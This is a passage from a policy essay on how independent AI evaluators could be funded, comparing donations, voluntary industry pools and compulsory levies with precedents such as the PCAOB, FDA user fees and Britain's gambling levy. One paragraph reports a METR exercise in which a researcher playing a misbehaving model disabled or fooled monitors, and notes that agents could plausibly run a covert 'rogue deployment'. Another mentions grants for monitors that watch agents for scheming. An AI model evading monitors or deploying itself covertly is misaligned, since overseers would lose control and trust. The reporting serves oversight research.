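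The shortage also depends on the task. Curi notes that many companies evaluate AI systems for clients, including Booz Allen, a large defence and technology contractor. Few of them may be able to judge whether a model could evade its developer's control, but more could check whether a company followed its own written procedures.

Defenders of donations also reply that donors have no editorial control. Transluce's written rule supports this, and such a rule is valuable because it lets staff refuse a request without arguing about it. But donors can still decide whether there will be another report. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood's tax filings show revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. Redwood then received the $36 million grant. Those figures probably exaggerate the swing, because American charities often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year it is promised.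 Redwood kept working through 2024 by spending its reserves, and nothing suggests that a donor was punishing it for a finding. But an organisation that has been through a year like that will know how much it depends on its donors' opinion of it.

The most persuasive reply is that evaluators funded by donations have published findings unfavorable to companies. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

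Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey in which it asked 16 of its own staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% had to give the same answer. Five chose a higher one. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of them had never directly answered the question.

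METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that conclusion largely on its own tests and the model's record in public use. METR (2026) published both its original review and a version that took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can easily see what the company's comments changed.

However, according to the same appendix, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. Anthropic let the review appear without redactions, and METR says it wants to limit the company's redaction rights in future. The review is therefore good evidence that METR was willing to criticise Anthropic and that Anthropic was willing to allow it on this occasion. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened if a finding had threatened a model's release. Refusing company money did not remove the veto, which came with the access, and a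 company that dislikes a report can also deny the evaluator access in future.

METR reported harsher findings to its donors in its *Progress Report* (2026). With access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it concluded that AI agents at those companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, and the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes.

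METR is a poor test of whether donors' shares distort findings, because it refuses more money from shareholding donors than most groups do. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, is a better test because Tallinn is its main funder. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's rating from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, but still ranks it first. Simple favouritism doesn't easily explain the lower rating. The ranking could reflect favouritism, or Anthropic could be the best of a poor group, and it isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone.

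### Can donations pay for enough of it?

METR calls hiring the main constraint on its work and says that fundraising limits hiring, especially as pay at AI companies rises sharply. Its review of Anthropic's argument covered one section of one company's report and took nine weeks from start to publication. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the review didn't apply to. More staff wouldn't have removed all of the delay, because some of it came from exchanging drafts with Anthropic, but they could have worked on other companies' reports at the same time.

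Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the opposite approach to METR's. Apollo, which also evaluates frontier models, wants the field to grow to resemble larger, established industries and argues that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work". This argument is hard to dismiss if every frontier AI company needs regular examination, because an evaluator living on donations has to raise more money each time a company asks for more work.

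Berger defends philanthropy on the grounds that donors funded this work before anyone else would. He told Smith that research groups such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that government institutes have struggled to keep staff. Much more of this money may soon be available. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger estimates that giving away 10% of those assets each year would provide about $40 billion. That is nearly five thousand times what METR spent in 2024, so even the small part that went to evaluation would be plenty.

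Donations could grow enough to pay for scrutiny of the whole industry, but the new donors would mostly owe their fortunes to the companies under scrutiny, and METR's rule is meant to exclude such money. An evaluator could accept it and lose much of the independence that made donations attractive, or refuse it and stay small. Foundations with no large holdings in AI could solve this problem if they gave enough.

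Donors also influence which risks evaluators study. METR focuses on whether people might lose control of AI, and it found donors who share that concern, but groups with other concerns have to find their own donors. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of more advanced AI. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient. Elmore has a stake in the matter, and Coefficient could have turned the group down because it thought the work was weak. The founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety project that Coefficient also declined to fund, described a field with "effectively one big funder".

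Coefficient partly concedes the point. In October 2025 it admitted that it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and urged other donors to "correct our blind spots". Berger also thinks philanthropy should back causes with a strong ethical argument but no majority support, which is how Coefficient came to fund AI safety when most people found it strange. The same freedom lets donors pass over risks that most people care about. Careful evaluators working under strict rules on editorial control can't correct that, because they could publish only accurate reports and still never test a risk that no donor cares about.

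## The case for voluntary industry pools and donations at arm's length

Donors without AI shares may never give enough to pay for scrutiny of the whole industry, but the AI companies easily could. In an industry pool, the companies provide the money and the pool's own board hires the evaluators, so that no company chooses its own examiner. A single company can do something similar by giving to an irrevocable trust. The company can't take the gift back, and the trustees must spend it on the purpose set in the trust's founding agreement.

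Suppose five companies each pay $20 million a year into a pool, and an evaluator working for the pool publishes a damning report on one of them. Under a direct contract, that company could hire a different evaluator next year, but here the pool's board awards the next job. The company could stop contributing, but the pool would still have $80 million a year, enough to keep funding the evaluator's work. So the evaluator has to satisfy the board and has much less reason to worry about displeasing any one company.

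A board can also buy work that no company would order for itself, such as the same test run on every company's models. A pool needs no new law, so the companies could set one up while Congress is still debating the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said pooled funding would be better than paying Accenture directly, so at least one likely contributor accepts the principle.

Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few frontier AI companies. A voluntary pool still depends on that goodwill, but mostly when companies join or renew, and much less when an unwelcome report is due.

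### The AI Safety Fund

AI companies have already tried a small pool. The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all founding members of the Forum, and from the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The page does not list Meta or xAI as contributors.

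An outside body, the Meridian Institute, first ran the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum called it the "independent administrator" in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, which is the donor companies' own industry body, has managed the fund directly ever since. Nobody seems to have planned this, but it removed the fund's main claim to be at arm's length.

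In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants totalling more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that watch AI agents for signs of scheming (secretly working against the people they are supposed to serve), and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, to test whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* attributes the selection to a "rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers.

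Faculty also received a grant for automated red-teaming of biological risks. It now leads Accenture's evaluation of Anthropic, one of the grant's funders. A pool can't make an evaluator independent of a company that also hires it directly, so a serious pool would need a rule about its grantees' other clients.

We can't tell from the fund's record whether companies would keep paying for reports that criticise them, because the fund has mostly bought research and tests. It previously supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes as addressing whether models could help malicious people do dangerous virology work. A company can run such a test on its own models without publishing the score. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow research projects.

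### A bigger fund that would hire the assessors

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed the AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. The fund would pay for assessments of the companies themselves. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which at the spending levels of the time came to between $10 million and $50 million for each top company. Five companies would therefore raise $50 million to $250 million a year.

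The formula counts capital spending, which is enormous for a company that builds its own data centres but might be very small for one that rents the same computing power. A fairer formula would also count the cost of renting.

The fund would choose and pay the assessors, who would need strong security and a record of red-teaming. It would keep a list of approved methods, written and updated with help from experts in industry, universities and nonprofits. Assessors would rotate away from a company after a set period, as the auditors of listed companies must in Britain. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. It isn't clear what sanctions a voluntary fund could impose, since its most serious penalty would be to expel a company that may already want to leave.

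Pools also raise a competition law problem. If rival companies jointly decide which tests a model must pass, they could use the process to delay one another's products, shut out a newcomer or swap confidential plans. To address this, Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit administer the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This would help if the nonprofit kept each company's information from the others and made its own decisions about tests. Nonprofit status alone would not be enough, because most trade associations are nonprofits too.

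Their precedent for the independent administrator was Meridian's management of the AI Safety Fund, but Meridian had announced the month before that it was closing. A new fund would do well to name a successor to its administrator in its founding documents.

### The Health Effects Institute

Air pollution research offers a much longer record. In 1977 the US Clean Air Act required vehicle makers to test the health effects of their emissions. The makers had a poor relationship with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which led to what Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, calls "dueling, defensive science". In 1980 the two sides launched the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit that Greenbaum later led, to produce research both could trust. HEI typically receives balanced funding from the EPA and the vehicle industry, according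 to its *HEI Sponsors* page.

The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on who sits on the institute's board, and they can suggest questions for its five-year research plan. The board then appoints a research committee without asking the sponsors, and the committee picks studies by competition. A separate committee reviews the results, which is sensible because people who chose a study may want it to look like a good choice. The institute publishes every result, positive or negative, along with the reviewers' commentary.

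It also refuses to take positions on policy. Greenbaum explains that if it backed a rule, people might read its later findings as an attempt to justify that position. An AI evaluator that campaigns for a law has the same problem when it reports on a model covered by that law.

The institute's most famous test began with a study by Harvard researchers, who followed more than 8,000 adults and 14,000 children in six American cities. In 1993 they reported that people in Steubenville, Ohio, which had the dirtiest air, were 26% more likely to die early than people in Portage, Wisconsin, which had the cleanest. They mainly blamed fine particles, such as soot from burning fuel. The EPA drew on this study and many others in 1997 when it set its first limits on these particles.

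According to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* (2012), manufacturers, power companies, steelmakers, carmakers and others that stood to lose money spent millions trying to disprove the science and defeat the limits. Critics demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, and the researchers feared that hostile analysts would search the records for anything they could attack. As a compromise, the researchers gave a warehouse full of data to the Health Effects Institute.

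The reanalysis took three years. It compared a sample of the original questionnaires and death certificates with the file that the Harvard team had analysed. It also found a programming error that had lost about 1% of the follow-up time. Correcting the error added 14 deaths and left the main conclusions alone. In 2000 the institute confirmed the original findings, including the 26% figure. (The Harvard account comes from the school that did the study, but Inside Climate News reports the same outcome.)

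An institute partly funded by carmakers upheld a finding they had helped to fight. This is good evidence that a pool can reach conclusions its funders dislike. But several things made this easier for the institute than it would be for an AI pool.

The EPA had based a rule on the Harvard study and presumably wanted to see it confirmed. Whatever the institute found would disappoint one of its two main funders. A pool funded only by AI companies would have no funder with opposing interests. Rival companies might enjoy harsh reports about each other, but they would all prefer tests that are cheap and easy to pass.

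The bad news also affected the whole industry at once, so no carmaker could have gained an advantage over its rivals by withdrawing. A report on one company's AI model might delay that model while competitors kept selling theirs, which gives the company a much stronger reason to leave.

A company's departure would also do more damage to the pool of five AI companies than to the Health Effects Institute. The *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 19 vehicle and engine makers as sponsors. If they split half of the institute's core budget equally, losing one would cut that budget by less than 3%. Losing one of the five AI companies would cut the pool's budget by 20%.

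Finally, the carmakers had a legal duty to test their emissions, so they did not join the institute purely out of generosity. A voluntary pool may need no new law, but this one operated under an existing one. The Illinois audit law will put AI companies under a comparable duty from 2028. Public funding also brought outside scrutiny. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986) records that Congress had asked its audit office to examine the institute's controls and the credibility of its research.

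### What the tobacco companies' research bodies lacked

The tobacco industry also paid for research through separate organisations. In 1954 American cigarette companies set up a committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, and promised the public that it would investigate smoking and health. Outside scientists on an advisory board reviewed its ordinary grants. But much of the money went to general research on disease, and little of that research examined whether cigarettes were a cause. Industry lawyers also picked "special projects" that the advisory board never reviewed. In 2006 a US federal judge found that the companies had used the council in a long campaign to deceive the public about smoking.

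The council had a firewall, but the lawyers could spend money outside it. This is why it is so important that the Health Effects Institute requires its research committee to select *all* the research. If a pool lets its members pay for extra projects under the pool's name, readers will have trouble telling which projects the firewall covered.

A study of second-hand smoke in 16 American cities shows the risk of letting a company control research it funds. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* found that the study was designed to prevent regulation of smoking at work, and that its publications never clearly disclosed how much the tobacco company RJ Reynolds had shaped it. The researchers combined results from workplaces that restricted smoking with results from workplaces that didn't, which makes workplaces in general look fairly clean and hides how much a ban would help people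 in the smoky ones.

Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007) later replied to the study's lead author in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, saying that RJ Reynolds had originated the study and substantially controlled it throughout. They argued that a proper analysis of the same data supported the opposite conclusion, that smoke-free policies would halve the exposure of people who lived with smokers and nearly eliminate it for most others. The Health Effects Institute requires a full report of every analysis and has access to the underlying data, so its reviewers would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

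Philip Morris International launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017 and pledged it about $80 million a year for 12 years. The foundation was formally a separate body with its own board, but Philip Morris was its only funder. Part of its purpose was to help smokers switch to less harmful products, which Philip Morris was selling. The World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same.

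This arrangement suited Philip Morris without any need to interfere with individual grants, because the board could choose projects freely only within a purpose that already matched the company's business plan. An AI company could do the same by endowing a trust to study, say, how AI can defend computer networks. The trustees might be honest and publish everything, and still never examine whether the company's own models are good at attacking those networks.

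### Meta's trust for the Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board also depends on one company for funding, but it exists to scrutinize that company's conduct. The board reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts but not its policy recommendations (Axios, *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board*, 2022).

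Meta, then called Facebook, created the trust in 2019 with $130 million. A professional trust company holds the money. Separate individual trustees manage a company, owned by the trust, that hires the staff and signs contracts with the board's members. The trustees direct payments for salaries and running costs, and they can remove a member who does the job badly. Meta therefore cannot directly cut a member's pay or dismiss a member over a decision it objects to.

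Facebook did keep some influence over the trust. In the original design, it could appoint further trustees, and changes to how the trust invested its money needed Facebook's consent (Thomas, Duda and Maurer, *Independence With a Purpose*, 2019). Facebook's *Oversight Board Third Deed of Amendment* (2020) also let it choose which trustee served as chair. Under the current agreement, published by the Oversight Board (2025), the trustees can amend the terms only if Meta agrees. Meta can't amend them by itself either, which is an advantage of the restriction.

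Harris (2019) wrote in *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* that Facebook's first gift to the board was supposed to cover about six years. Facebook said it intended to keep funding the board, and for a while it did so generously. It announced another $150 million in July 2022. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that the company promised at least $30 million a year for three years in 2024.

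The next top-up, in May 2026, was only $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. The trust already had other money, and the board says it can now operate through 2028. Carozza, the board's co-chair, announced the gift in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* and praised "Meta's leadership" in supporting independent oversight. The praise is a little awkward because the board judges Meta, though thanking a donor is normal courtesy.

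According to sources cited in Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, Meta cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled more cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs. Platformer attributed the cuts to budget pressure and changing priorities and did not link them to any ruling, so a watchdog can evidently lose funding for reasons unrelated to its decisions.

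The trust agreement allows all of this. It makes past gifts irrevocable but, with one narrow exception, doesn't require anyone to give more. The trust therefore protects the board well against a sudden attack but poorly against a gradual loss of interest. Members who rule against Meta this year will still be paid this year, but they know that Meta will soon decide whether the board will continue.

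Meta can deprive the board of work as well as money. Platformer's sources said Meta had recently been referring fewer cases and policy questions to it. The trustees don't have to rely on Meta alone, because the trust's purpose covers "one or more online platforms." One option under discussion is a new body that would do similar work for other companies. An AI trust with a single founder should probably have the same flexibility from the start.

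### When the givers can stop giving

Under any arrangement of this kind, a company can promise to support scrutiny while scrutiny is popular and quietly stop when it becomes expensive or embarrassing. The Oversight Board is now discovering this weakness. The only real protection is to make the company commit its money well before it knows what the watchdog will find.

The Health Effects Institute renews its research plan and funding every five years. The EPA awarded it $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). A sponsor angered by a report in the second year has three years to calm down and will see many other reports before the next renewal.

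Funding is safer when companies pay in advance than when they promise to pay later. Philip Morris pledged to fund its foundation for 12 years, but the arrangement ended after about six years, when the foundation took a final payment and said it would accept no more tobacco money. An AI pool could require each member to keep three years of contributions in the fund at all times. A company that left after a bad report would already have paid for three more years of scrutiny, and quite possibly some of that scrutiny would cover the company itself.

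An endowment would go further. As long as it earned 4% a year, an endowment of $1.25 billion would provide $50 million annually. Companies can raise money on this scale voluntarily, as Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $2 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. The difficulty is persuading companies to give up control of the money.

Funders would have one respectable reason to refuse to give up the power to withhold money, which is that trustees can become lazy and tests that are useful in 2027 may be worthless by 2030. Without that power, funders can't put pressure on a fund that is doing poor work, and neither can anyone else unless the founding agreement lets outsiders remove the trustees. Five-year funding seems a reasonable compromise because it outlasts most disputes over a single report and still gives the fund a reason to stay competent.

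None of this helps with a company that never joins. It avoids both the contribution and the examination, while its more careful rivals pay and are examined. If enough companies stay out, the pool will mostly fund examinations of the companies that need them least. The members can't fix that by making promises, and a government may eventually have to make every company pay, as Britain did when it replaced gambling companies' voluntary contributions with a compulsory levy.

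## The case for a compulsory levy

A levy covers companies that would never join a voluntary pool. As in a pool, someone other than the companies hires the evaluators. But because the law sets the charge, a company that dislikes a report can't withhold the next year's money. Taxpayers don't have to cover the cost either.

Like the defenders of direct payment, advocates of a levy think the companies should pay. Kalkar and colleagues draw on an old argument from the economics of safety rules: people who run a risky activity know the most about its dangers, but may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. A levy makes companies spend more on understanding the dangers but doesn't by itself make them share what they already know, so a levy law would also have to give evaluators a right of access.

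### From the fee to the finding

In November 2026 Kalkar and colleagues published a design for a fund that would pay IVOs, the licensed private evaluators. A law would require companies to pay in advance and would allow enforcement against those that didn't. Kalkar and colleagues don't propose a rate, but each company's fee would depend on the work it was likely to create: how many model families it has, how much they change, how much access the evaluators need and how complex the assessments are. Smaller firms would pay less, on a sliding scale. A publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget and fees.

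A fund administrator would collect the money and hire the evaluators. It would sit inside the body that licenses evaluators but have its own governors, and neither companies nor evaluators could help govern it. An official who could both license evaluators and hire them would have a great deal of power over them, which is a good reason to separate the two jobs.

The administrator would divide the money among five accounts. The first pays for ordinary evaluations. The second is a protected reserve for repeating tests, retesting models and responding to incidents. The third makes open, time-limited grants for shared methods, training and new evaluators. The fourth pays for public reports on the combined findings, and the fifth covers the cost of running the fund, including security and appeals. The reserve may be the cleverest part. An evaluator that has made a mistake has as much reason as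 the company to dislike a second test, so neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto spending from the reserve.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that can manage computer networks. The administrator invites bids, and evaluators submit plans for the tests they would run. A committee, whose members serve fixed terms and step aside when they have a conflict of interest, rejects bidders that lack the skills, staff or security for the job before it compares prices. If several bidders remain, it rotates the work among them or holds a competition. The company can object that an evaluator has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it can't choose the evaluator.

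The administrator pays in stages, for example when the evaluator finishes collecting data, delivers evidence that others can inspect and submits its final assessment. To be paid, the evaluator must have used qualified staff and followed its approved plan, or justified any changes. Payment does not depend on the result. An evaluator gets no bonus for a favourable report or for finding more failures, since the latter would encourage it to report trivial ones.

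The design doesn't specify who would choose the "independently selected" committee, and whoever does will hold much of the power that the companies have lost. (Kalkar and Chowdhury both work at Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems and could presumably bid for this money.) A similar arrangement has worked on a small scale in an Indian experiment that randomly assigned pollution auditors to factories and paid them from a central pool. The larger precedents are national levies that have collected money for years, though none does quite what an AI levy would do.

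### The fee behind American company audits

After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Listed companies, investment funds and brokers pay for it through an annual "accounting support fee".

The PCAOB works out the total bill first and then divides it. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company pays if its shares were worth more than $75 million on average over the previous year. Its share of the bill equals its share of the combined market value of all the payers. Investment funds pay only if they are worth more than $500 million, and only a tenth of their value counts.

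In 2026 listed companies and funds owed $280.3 million of the PCAOB's $306 million fee, and brokers owed the rest, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. A company with 1% of the combined market value therefore owed about $2.8 million, and doubling every share price would not have changed anyone's bill.

A company that pays the PCAOB late owes interest at 6% a year. A much worse penalty is that, with a few exceptions, its auditor may not sign a clean opinion on its accounts until it has paid. Investors expect that opinion, so the PCAOB rarely needs to do more than send an invoice. An AI levy could work the same way by barring evaluators from certifying any model whose developer was behind on its payments.

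The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, controls the budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes months of exchanges in which the SEC gave guidance, sent back a preliminary budget with comments and then approved the final one. By law, the fee can't exceed the costs the PCAOB is allowed to recover.

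There is decent evidence that this oversight made company accounts more believable. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings news once the PCAOB's oversight had begun. The oversight reached companies at different times, depending on their financial year and auditor, which helps to separate its effect from other market events.

However, listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The fee pays for the body that checks the auditors, so its record is little evidence of what would happen if a levy paid the auditors too. Brundage and colleagues want a PCAOB-style "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. They say only that other ways of paying the auditors should be explored urgently. Kalkar and colleagues go much further than this precedent.

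### What drug makers pay the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a closer match, because its fees pay the staff who judge each product. Drug makers have paid these fees since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. For the year that began in October 2026, a company pays $4,600,753 to submit an application that includes clinical data and half as much for one that doesn't, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. It also pays $416,857 a year for each approved product, with some exemptions. The FDA's base revenue from these fees is about $1.5 billion before adjustments.

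By law, application fees supply 20% of the money and annual charges supply 80%, according to the Federal Register. Companies pay the annual charge only on approved products. The FDA sets a revenue target first, then divides it by the number of products it expects to charge for. For 2026 it aimed to collect $1,244,830,400 from 2,815 annual charges, or $442,213 each, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA's Annual Prescription Drug Fees Rise to Fund Reviews and Staffing*. An extra approval slightly lowers the next year's charge for everyone but doesn't change the target, so the charge doesn't reward the FDA for approving drugs. If an AI levy charges companies for each model on sale, it should also set the revenue target first.

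The FDA spends the money on drug review. Every five years it negotiates goals for this work with the industry, including deadlines for reviewing applications, and sends them to Congress. A reviewer can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, so the companies are paying for a prompt decision whether or not the drug is approved.

Drug companies do get faster answers in return for their fees. In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The median is now 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. The Chamber is a business lobby, and it compares an average with a median, but the improvement is too large to be explained by that mismatch. The fees haven't replaced public money, because the law requires them to supplement what Congress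 provides.

### Did the fees make drugs less safe?

In 2002 the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that 3.1% of the new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. Those percentages represent only six and nine drugs, so the difference could easily be chance.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that the FDA's approvals bunched up just before its review deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were several times as likely as other drugs to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive a severe warning. FDA officials disputed some of the data, but in 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Difficult applications may take longer to review, which would produce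 some of the same pattern. But the 2012 study also found signs that the deadlines cut short the last stage of the FDA's deliberations, which is harder to explain that way.

Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access to drugs under the fee system had also saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn had led to the loss of at most 56,000 years.

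The evidence therefore suggests that the harm came from the deadlines more than from the money. The two came together because the industry wanted deadlines in return for paying. AI companies racing one another would probably ask for deadlines too, but a legislature could refuse, or let an evaluator that runs out of time report that it hasn't finished.

### Britain's gambling levy

Britain first tried a voluntary system for gambling, in which operators had to contribute to research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm but could decide how much. Much of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that commissioned treatment and research. In 2022 the National Health Service in England stopped taking GambleAware's money for its gambling clinics, partly because patients were uncomfortable using services that the industry had paid for.

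A compulsory levy replaced these contributions in April 2025. Operators pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of their gross gambling yield, roughly what customers stake minus what they win back. Online casinos and bookmakers pay the top rate. The Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator, calculated most operators' first bills by taking nine months of the figures they already report to it and scaling them up to a full year. An operator that doesn't pay by 1 October can lose its licence, according to Public Gaming's *First statutory gambling levy invoices to be issued by UKGC this September*.

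The gambling levy raised just under £120 million in its first year. The government's guidance page, *Statutory gambling levy*, says all of it must go to research, prevention and treatment. Half is meant for treatment, 30% for prevention and 20% for research. Public bodies decide who receives it. In a ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 2nd December 2025* (2025), the government called this "independent and sustainable funding" for the first time.

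The money still passes through charities, and the changeover was hard on them. The health service took over commissioning treatment only in April 2026, a year after the levy began, and GambleAware closed. GamCare, the largest provider of treatment and support, built up a £16 million buffer to protect its services, according to SBC News' *GamCare banks £16m buffer to protect frontline services under levy transition* (2026). In November 2026 the government's public health office provisionally allocated £39.7 million to 40 organisations for prevention, according to Evans' *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations* (2026).

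It is too early to say whether the levy has reduced gambling harm, but it shows that a government can start collecting money well before it is ready to spend it. An AI evaluator with eight months of reserves, as METR had at the end of 2024, could close during a similar gap if its donors assumed that an AI levy had made their money unnecessary.

### What 0.05% would raise

The proposed AI Assessment Fund would charge companies 0.05% of their capital spending on AI. The same rate on revenue would raise about $25 million a year from OpenAI. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised in December. If the companies covered together earned $100 billion a year from AI, a round number chosen for the example, the levy would raise $50 million a year.

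| Rate on $100 billion of revenue | Raised each year | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $50 million | About six times what METR spent in 2024 |
| 0.35% | $350 million | The PCAOB's 2027 budget |
| 0.4% | $400 million | The yearly average that Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest in embedded evaluation |
| 1.1% | $1.1 billion | What the gambling levy's top rate would bring in |

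The PCAOB figure comes from *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026). The SEC has not yet approved the budget. At 0.05%, the levy would transform the nonprofit evaluators, but it wouldn't pay for evaluators to work full-time inside every frontier AI company. That would probably take a rate several times higher. Even at 0.4%, a company would pay only 40 cents of every $100 it earned, so cost is a weak argument against a levy.

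A levy on revenue has two drawbacks, though. Google sells AI together with search, email and office software, so somebody would have to decide how much of its income counts. A company could also train a dangerous model, use it only internally and owe nothing on it. Adding a fixed charge for each large model in training to the percentage levy would address the second problem. The FDA's application fee works similarly, because a company owes it before selling any of the drug.

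A percentage also raises more money as the industry grows, whether or not there is more to examine. The PCAOB's method avoids this by setting the budget first and then dividing the bill. It would also make funding steadier in AI, where there would be so few payers. In the example, OpenAI alone supplies half the money, so with a percentage, a bad year for OpenAI could force the fund to lay off evaluators. Under the PCAOB's method, the other companies would make up the difference.

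### Depending on the industry

A regulator funded by an industry's fees may start to treat the industry as its customer. The usual reply, that no single company can withdraw its funding, is correct, but the companies can still act together, and they have the most influence when the law comes up for renewal.

The FDA's fees show how this happens. The FDA will lose the right to collect them when the current law expires on 30 September 2027, unless a new one replaces it. Industry representatives and the FDA held 127 negotiating sessions on the terms for 2028 to 2032, according to Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*. Patient and consumer groups had a separate series of meetings. The seventh, in May 2026, lasted half an hour and was held mainly to confirm that the negotiations with industry were over, according to the FDA's minutes (2026).

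The industry seems to have won concessions in its fee negotiations with the FDA. The FDA had considered a $10 million penalty for companies that ran their first human trials abroad. By April the plan was instead a $2 million discount for running them in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The draft agreement published in August would halve the application fee for a drug with at least one new early trial based in the United States. It would also cut the FDA's base revenue by about $48 million and lower the maximum reserve the agency may hold, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). Most of the revenue cut reflects savings on administration, and none of this shows that the FDA approved a drug it should have refused. But an agency has a reason to please the companies that fund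 it if they also help set its budget.

A levy can be permanent. The PCAOB's fee has no expiry date, and the companies that pay it don't negotiate its terms every five years. An AI levy could take the same form, and the companies would have to argue about its size in public, like anyone else. But a permanent law is harder to correct if the legislature chooses a bad formula, which is quite likely in an industry that changes this fast. It would be safer to put the duty to pay in the law and let a public body adjust the rate.

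### Small firms

Small firms complain about most levies, but large companies could pay most of this one. When the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board first billed companies, the 1,000 largest paid 87% of the total, and almost two-thirds of the payers owed $1,000 or less, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*. A threshold could exempt most AI start-ups.

The law should exempt small companies from the levy but still subject them to examination, because a small company can build a dangerous model. The levy on larger companies could pay for these examinations. Those companies would object to subsidising a rival, but they would also suffer if the rival caused a disaster that turned the public against the whole industry.

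### What a legislature gives

A levy protects evaluators from the companies but leaves them exposed to politicians. The PCAOB had about as much legal protection as Congress can give. Under the law that created it, its fees are not public money and its spending doesn't need annual approval from Congress, as the CFA Institute's *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025) points out. The White House budget office nevertheless applies automatic federal spending cuts to it. In 2026 the PCAOB had to hold back $20.6 million, but it could spend the $22.8 million it had held back the year before, so the cuts delay its spending.

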